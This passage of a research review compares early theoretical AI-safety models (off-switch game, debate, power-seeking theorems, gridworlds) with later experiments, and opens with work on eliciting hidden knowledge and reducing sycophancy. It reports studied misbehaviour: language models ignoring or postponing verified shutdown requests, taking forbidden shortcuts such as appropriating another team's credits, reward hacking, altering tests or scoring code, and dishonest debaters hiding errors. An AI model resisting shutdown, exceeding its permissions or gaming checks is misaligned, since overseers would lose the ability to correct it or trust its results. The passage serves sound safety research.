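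Karvonen and colleagues tested for it by fine-tuning models on the tastes and nationalities of 100 invented people. The oracle received activations from a prompt that contained only a name, so reconstructing the prompt wouldn't help. On the open-weight models, oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models with no oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles are therefore doing some translation, but nobody can yet tell whether a given answer came from translation or reconstruction. The low scores may also be partly due to the fine-tuned models, which answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but were close to chance on the same facts in yes-or-no form.

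None of this work adds a penalty that would favour translation. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it reads, so it already contains everything needed to simulate a reader. *Building Better Activation Oracles* instead proposes changes to the data and inputs, such as using activations from several layers and text generated by the model.

A further problem may arise if developers train an oracle on a model that is already hiding something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) kept the training procedure fixed and varied only whether the activations came from the ordinary model or from one trained to conceal a word. It reports blind spots for particular concepts. If this holds more widely, developers would do better to train oracles on an earlier version of the model, because they can be more confident that it conceals nothing.

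### Describing the evaluator to the model

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) accept that the feedback is flawed and tell the model how flawed it is. Each training example includes a description of the evaluator. In deployment, the model instead receives a description of a better evaluator than any in training.

In the second experiment, a model judges whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem is correct. If the answer is wrong, the model earns 1 point for saying so or *s* points for agreeing with the user, where *s* is the evaluator's suggestibility. The label gives the value of *s*, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. In the final test, the label is 0%.

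| Training | Agrees with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels in random order | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average in the last row is misleading because six of the nine runs learned to follow the label, while three stayed about as sycophantic as the original model. This is the most direct measurement of how often training goes wrong, but with only nine runs, three failures are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

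The reward makes this problem easier than ARC's. The honest answer earns more whenever *s* is below 1, so training directly rewarded honesty about wrong answers for part of the range. The model only had to continue a pattern it had already learned. If the values of *s* were spread evenly, a model without labels would earn the same on average for honesty and for agreement, which would explain why training without labels changed so little.

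In the other experiment, the model had no honest examples to learn from. It was trained on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then had to write under the label "unbiased". An AI grader rated 64.8% of its paired answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training on the same articles without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented roughly half of the drop.

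Harris and colleagues hope to use a model's knowledge of an ideal evaluator, and they relate this method to the direct translator and the human simulator. In the runs that worked, the model still simulates an evaluator, though a better one. This makes no difference for sums, because an evaluator who can't be swayed gives the true answer. In the vault case, "an ideal evaluator" could mean someone with all the predictor's knowledge, or the best-informed person one could imagine. If the predictor has learned something that no person has, these two evaluators give different answers, and nothing in the training data favours the first.

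### Knowledge that nobody planted

Researchers deliberately planted the quirky behaviour, the secret words and the invented people in these networks, and a short fine-tuning run may store such things in an unusually accessible place. Because of this concern, Karvonen and colleagues used secret-word models whose training data was 90% ordinary conversation. It is also hard to be sure that a model with planted behaviour knows its answer is false. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests lie detectors on 13 models that each discuss their hidden behaviour in their chain of thought and deny it when asked. One of them does badly on math questions in English but normally in any other language.

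*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models, whose developers had their own reasons for making them withhold or misstate facts. In one set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned these models to be honest. Some training examples were conversations in which the assistant gives a dishonest reply and then an honest one, and the researchers trained the models only on the honest reply.

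Ordinary chat data also made the models score as more honest, even though the data had nothing to do with honesty. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, rewrite the same data. The original replies may have made the models adopt values from outside China, which the honesty test would have counted as telling the truth. So a rise in honest answers doesn't by itself show that training taught a model to report what it knows. The model may have learned to imitate a different group of people instead, which is again a kind of human simulation.

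### Whether shared concepts make the tests too easy

The right answers are known in all of these experiments. Mallen and colleagues say there is no practical alternative, because nobody could score the methods without true labels. But a vault owner needs the reporter when no such labels exist, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could then fail without anyone noticing until the consequences were serious. The best an experimenter can do is hide the labels from the training process and avoid choosing a prompt, layer or method because it scores well on them.

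The concepts in these tests are human ones too. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about diamonds, sums and movie reviews, so it probably has something close to the human concept for each. ARC's main argument against penalties on complexity was that translation becomes very long when the predictor uses unfamiliar concepts. A probe with a few thousand weights can't test that argument if the model already represents the human concept. Good results on quirky models therefore provide very little evidence about ontology mismatch.

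Researchers who build these tests reply that this is the right place to start. The post that introduced *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* argues that if people could reliably find out whether an AI knows that its measurements are false, they could train it not to tamper with them. The post's best guess is that this is the most important and most tractable kind of latent knowledge to elicit. "Somebody interfered with the camera" is a human concept even if the method of interference is not. Christiano and colleagues estimate that at least half of the remaining difficulty would be left even if AI and people shared every concept. Methods still fail on shared concepts such as school mathematics, where a character's opinion can mislead a reporter. Such a reporter isn't ready for a predictor with alien concepts.

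The reply justifies doing the work in this order, but someone still has to do the later part. One could start with Rayworld, the flat world of moving discs, where the network seemed to predict frames without representing the room. An experimenter could take labels from an observer who can be fooled by a hidden disc, train a reporter only on scenes where the observer is right, and test it on scenes where the observer is wrong. The experimenter would still know the truth, because the simulator records where each disc is, but the network, unlike a language model, would have learned its concepts without any human text.

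## How earlier theoretical models fared against real systems

Before the vault example, researchers had already used small models to draw conclusions about AI systems that didn't exist yet. Four of these models, published between 2016 and 2019, are now old enough to compare with real systems. Two led to guarantees that a robot unsure what people want will let them switch it off, and that two AIs debating each other will lead a judge to the truth. The other two led to warnings that most goals make it useful to seek power, and that agents will exploit a badly chosen reward.

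A real system may fail in the way a theoretical model predicted. If the predicted failure occurs for a different reason, it is weaker evidence for the model. A guarantee can be mathematically correct and still not apply to a real system, because one of its assumptions is false in practice.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagined a robot that is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass the person in charge, or it can switch itself off. It can also propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's aim is to maximise *U*, but it doesn't know what *U* is. Its incentive to wait is the average value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

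Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E stands for an average over the robot's beliefs, and π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. A rational person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 7 on average, and Δ is 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive when the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The robot loses nothing by allowing a shutdown, because the person orders one only when the action would have been bad.

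If this person decides wrongly 20% of the time, though, waiting is worth 5 and Δ falls to 1. At 40%, waiting is worth only 3, and the robot does better to act without asking. A robot that is certain of *U* has no reason to wait for anyone who might get it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that it depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that when the person isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

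Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the robot's uncertainty doesn't include its own programming errors. In his example, a safe action has a reward of 1 and a risky one has a reward of 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. That robot believes the risky action's reward is always at least 2, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the reward is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The reward in every other case is at most 2, so the average is negative whatever the person recommends.

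Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. The faulty robot treats an order to shut down as information about θ, and under its mistaken formula no value of θ makes stopping worthwhile. If programmers hard-code it to obey the order, the average rises to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid the place where the button works. Carey also tried giving the robot, when it was shut down, the reward it expected from continuing. This worked when avoiding the button slightly reduced the robot's reward, but failed when avoiding it slightly increased the reward.

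Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. In their example, an AI has some code that will delete files for the person. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the AI knows which version the code suits. The payoffs for running the code are:

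| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks, the person can base the decision only on the operating system version, and does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is 1.75. The best policy therefore sometimes has the AI act without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and has the same goal.

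Garber and colleagues also proved that if the AI knows everything the person knows, there is an optimal policy in which it never asks. The SmartVault nearly meets this condition, since the predictor has the owner's footage and understands the action sequence. But if the AI can pass on everything it observes, it can leave every decision to the person. An honest reporter would help restore the guarantee by passing on these observations. Partial communication is less reliable, and in some games it makes the AI defer less often.

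Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that the AI might not value learning and, even if it does, might not learn what people prefer.

The behaviour of today's language models shows how often they defer, but it can't refute the theorem, because developers don't build these models as agents with explicit probabilities for what their users want. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models, inserting requests to stop into recordings of agents working on programming tasks. Each model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the request's digital signature. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding problems, 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

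The table covers Terminal-Bench 2. The middle column comes from runs with no way to check a signature. For the last column, the researchers hid a fake request in data the model read during its task, so the right response was to continue the task.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, signature check available | Ignored an unsigned request | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
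| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

In the off-switch game, an order to stop matters because it reveals what the person wants. An unsigned message reveals less because anyone could have written it, which fits the finding that most models complied more often when they could verify the request. But some models carried on even after verifying a request. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after a successful check. In one case, Kimi was told that the token budget was nearly used up and that it should stop, but it wrote that it had to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This resembles the robot in the game that is sure it already knows what people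 want. The comparison is loose, however, because about half of the non-compliant responses on the coding problems included no reason.

Biyani and colleagues measured only how models respond to a request, so a model that persuaded its operator not to send one would get a perfect score.

### Debate and hidden errors

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AIs to argue in front of a human judge. Each AI states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. The method relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

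To analyse it, they replaced the judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice can win a debate about question *q* if

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1

In words, Alice has a first statement *x*₁ such that, for every reply *x*₂ from Bob, she has a further statement *x*₃, and so on, until *H* decides for her. Without a debate, *H* can answer only questions it can work out alone. If one AI gives *H* a solution to check, *H* can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. In a debate where the number of statements can also grow polynomially, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however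 long it takes.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to split her count between the two halves, and says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows the second figure is wrong and picks that half. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob picks the second half again. Two rounds later, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. For a billion numbers, this takes about 30 rounds.

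The first test of debate used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, which the debaters chose. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters couldn't fake pixels, and Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if whatever the debaters reveal is genuine.

The theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of the range contains the lie, but a real opponent may not. If Alice hides one error in her count for a billion numbers and Bob has to guess which half it is in each time, his chance of reaching it is about one in a billion. This difficulty came up in tests with human debaters and judges. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of the testers' post, calls it the obfuscated arguments problem. The testers fixed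 several other weaknesses in the rules, but they had no fix for this one. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. An honest opponent can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, which someone could also say about a long argument that is correct.

Later theorists tried to replace the assumption of unlimited computing power with a more realistic one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side with the right answer has the advantage even if its computing time is limited. In 2025, however, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted that in debates that divide a problem into simpler ones, a dishonest debater could still use a strategy that takes little computation but leaves the honest one with a far harder problem to solve.

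In an alternative called prover-estimator debate, the prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator says how probable each of them is. An honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only on questions where small errors in those probabilities don't change the answer. One reader admired the proof but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for such methods.

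*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) examines how much work the judge must do. It proves that for any problem debate can decide, the judge needs to look at only a small part of the transcript. The size of that part grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so it roughly doubles when the problem grows from a thousand items to a million.

Debates between language models have had mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models argue about stories that the judge hadn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. When weaker language models were the judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that debate helped weak judges when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but not consistently on other tasks. In a dispute about a story, an honest debater can quote the relevant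 passage, so these experiments are closer to the test with pixels than to a long argument with one bad step.

The guarantee for debate didn't hold because real debaters don't play optimally. This doesn't weaken ARC's counterexample to using labels from people with AI assistants, since Christiano and colleagues had assumed that methods such as debate would work.

### Power-seeking in Markov decision processes

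In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied what the best policy looks like across many different reward functions. Suppose one action shuts the agent down permanently, and the other leads to a junction from which it can settle in any of three states. An agent that cares enough about the distant future will head for the final state with the highest reward. If each of the four final states, including shutdown, is equally likely to have the highest reward, shutting down is best only one time in four. The underlying argument is that swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of the other final states turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on.

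The paper defines the power of a state roughly as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state that offers a choice between two final states has a power of 2/3, and one that offers a choice among three has a power of 3/4. However, an appendix gives a case in which one action leads to more power than another but is no more likely to be the best choice.

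Trained networks rarely behave optimally, so the theorem didn't apply to them directly. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended it to any decision-making process that can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing its goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, then included the effect of training. They assumed that an agent learns a reward function that leads to the right behaviour in every state it visited during training, and that all such functions are equally likely. The agent then enters a new state, where it can shut down or go to *n* other states, each of which it can keep returning to. By the same swap, *n*/(*n* + 1) of the possible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown if the agent cares enough about the future. With nine such states, that is 90%.

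The figure depends on treating all those reward functions as equally likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers this implausible, because it means that nothing an agent learns in training affects what it does in a new situation. His example is an unattended albino pet snake. A model that has learned not to steal ordinary snakes probably won't steal this one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake. Friedl and colleagues make a similar assumption when they call a training strategy indifferent, but they conclude from their theorem only that a bad agent is possible. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that one is likely, so they need the assumption to be roughly true.

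Thorstad also objects to a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which an agent tries to prevent a shutdown whenever it expects to do better by staying on. Nobody in that model asks the agent to stop. As in the off-switch game, such a request would be evidence that continuing could do harm, and an agent that cared about people's preferences would take it into account.

Turner came to have reservations too, arguing in 2022 that reward changes a network during training but need not become the network's goal. If so, studying randomly drawn reward functions may reveal little about what trained networks pursue. He made a related point when he criticized the builder and breaker game.

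*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often ten language models break rules to gain something useful, such as resources or more time to run. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget and can take another team's credits without the required approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs.

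Models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the official route was open. The number rose to 37 when the researchers blocked that route. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in less than 1% if it didn't.

Usefulness therefore matters, as it does in the theorems. But the theorems concern things that are useful for nearly any goal, whereas these models were trying to finish a single task. In 74 of the 83 clearest cases, they tried the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against users. They also cite an earlier experiment in which models often sabotaged a shutdown during a series of maths problems. Follow-up work suggested that ambiguous instructions could explain much of that behaviour.

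*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and counts two studies of self-preservation, both weakly positive. Both used dramatic situations, and in one of them a harmful action was the only way for the model to preserve its goal. The review concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to an end from simpler behaviour that the scenario triggers. Neither study looked for subtler strategies, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources over a long period. So the predicted failure has appeared, but mostly for reasons the theorems don't describe.

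### Reward gaming in small grids

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grids, each of which isolates one way for an agent to go wrong. The agent sees its reward but not a second score, which measures what the designers wanted. In one grid, a box blocks the way to the goal. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent that pushes the box straight down earns a reward of 45 but a hidden score of only 35, because it can't undo the move. A short detour, in which the agent pushes the box sideways, earns 43 on both. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore push the box down for 2 extra points, even though its hidden score is 8 points lower than if it had taken the detour.

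Leike and colleagues tested two reinforcement learning agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, and neither handled the grids satisfactorily. The warning assumes only that the reward will sometimes differ from what designers want, and that an agent will find the difference.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the grids to text and gave them to four language models without explaining the goal. One grid is a circular boat race, where the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction and the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two cells, even after writing that it was oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed the laps.

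The smaller models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on the reward settled into the same back-and-forth, earning a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration. They think the models are competent enough to find a rewarding trick at once, so they never try anything better. But the model that completed laps earned a reward of only 24 and a hidden score of 48. Going by these numbers, laps earn barely more reward than the trick, much as the training loss in the vault doesn't distinguish the two reporters. Better exploration alone might therefore not have been enough.

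Two other grids are reminders that a score can mislead:

- **Absent supervisor.** A shortcut costs the agent reward only while a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score. GPT-5-mini averaged a reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4, which looks like cheating behind the supervisor's back. However, all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they weren't exploiting the absence.
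- **Safe interruptibility.** One tile may switch the agent off, and the designers want the agent not to interfere with this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score of 41.3, but only because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it. After it had been switched off, it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

Before this training, the smaller models did badly on both measures, without the gap that appeared later. Training on the reward produced that gap in the boat race and the supervisor grid. Çağatan and Zhao tried crediting individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves and adding randomness to their choices, but none of these removed the problem. In another grid, some trained models learned to walk into the water, which ends the game. Each step loses a point, so drowning early scored better than wandering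 without finding the goal.

Similar behaviour has been reported outside grids. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that leading models sometimes altered tests or scoring code to get a higher score. Çağatan and Zhao think the same mechanism is involved, because the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, but they haven't shown that their results apply to coding agents.

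### How warnings and guarantees compare

| Model | Prediction | Later evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | An uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone | Fails if the robot has a faulty reward or private information, and language models don't follow the design | Guarantee lapsed |
| Debate | The honest side wins | Human debaters hid errors that opponents couldn't locate | Guarantee lapsed |
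| Power-seeking theorems | Most goals favour staying on and keeping options open | Models sometimes break rules or ignore requests to stop, often to finish a task | Failure appeared for another reason |
| Gridworld: boat race | An agent collects reward without doing the task | Language models did this with and without training on the reward | Failure appeared as described |
| Gridworld: absent supervisor | An agent misbehaves when nobody is watching | Untrained models took the shortcut either way | Failure appeared for another reason |

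The earlier models' warnings that something could go wrong held up better than their guarantees that it wouldn't. But warnings are easier to get right, because a single failure is enough to confirm a warning or disprove a guarantee.

Theoretical warnings did much worse when they predicted how often a behaviour would occur. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, 90% of possible goals favour avoiding shutdown when an AI has nine states to escape to. The models that Biyani and colleagues tested ignored between 0% and 12% of genuine shutdown requests when they could check the signature. The two figures measure different things, and developers had trained the tested models to follow instructions. However, the 90% figure leaves out the effect of such training because it assumes that all possible goals are equally likely.

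The guarantees were useful in a different way, because each came with a list of assumptions that critics could test one at a time. Carey changed the robot's reward function, Garber and colleagues changed what each side knows, and the human debaters did not play optimally. Each change led to a specific failure that designers could try to prevent.

These four models are also a biased sample, because they are famous. If someone predicted in 2017 that agents would fail in some way and they never did, hardly anyone would cite the prediction now. This makes warnings look more accurate than they are. The bias could also make guarantees look less reliable than they are, since ambitious ones attract critics, while a modest one that holds may get little attention. A fair comparison would follow up every model on a complete list, such as all those presented at one year's conferences.

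The gridworlds allow a small version of this check, because Leike and colleagues chose them before anyone knew how language models would behave, and Çağatan and Zhao report results for nine of them. Without any training on the grids, all four language models nearly solved the one where the agent has to stay out of the water and the one where it has to avoid whisky that would make its later moves random. They also did well on a third, where other agents may help or hinder them. Judging the 2017 warnings by the boat race alone would make them seem more accurate than they were.
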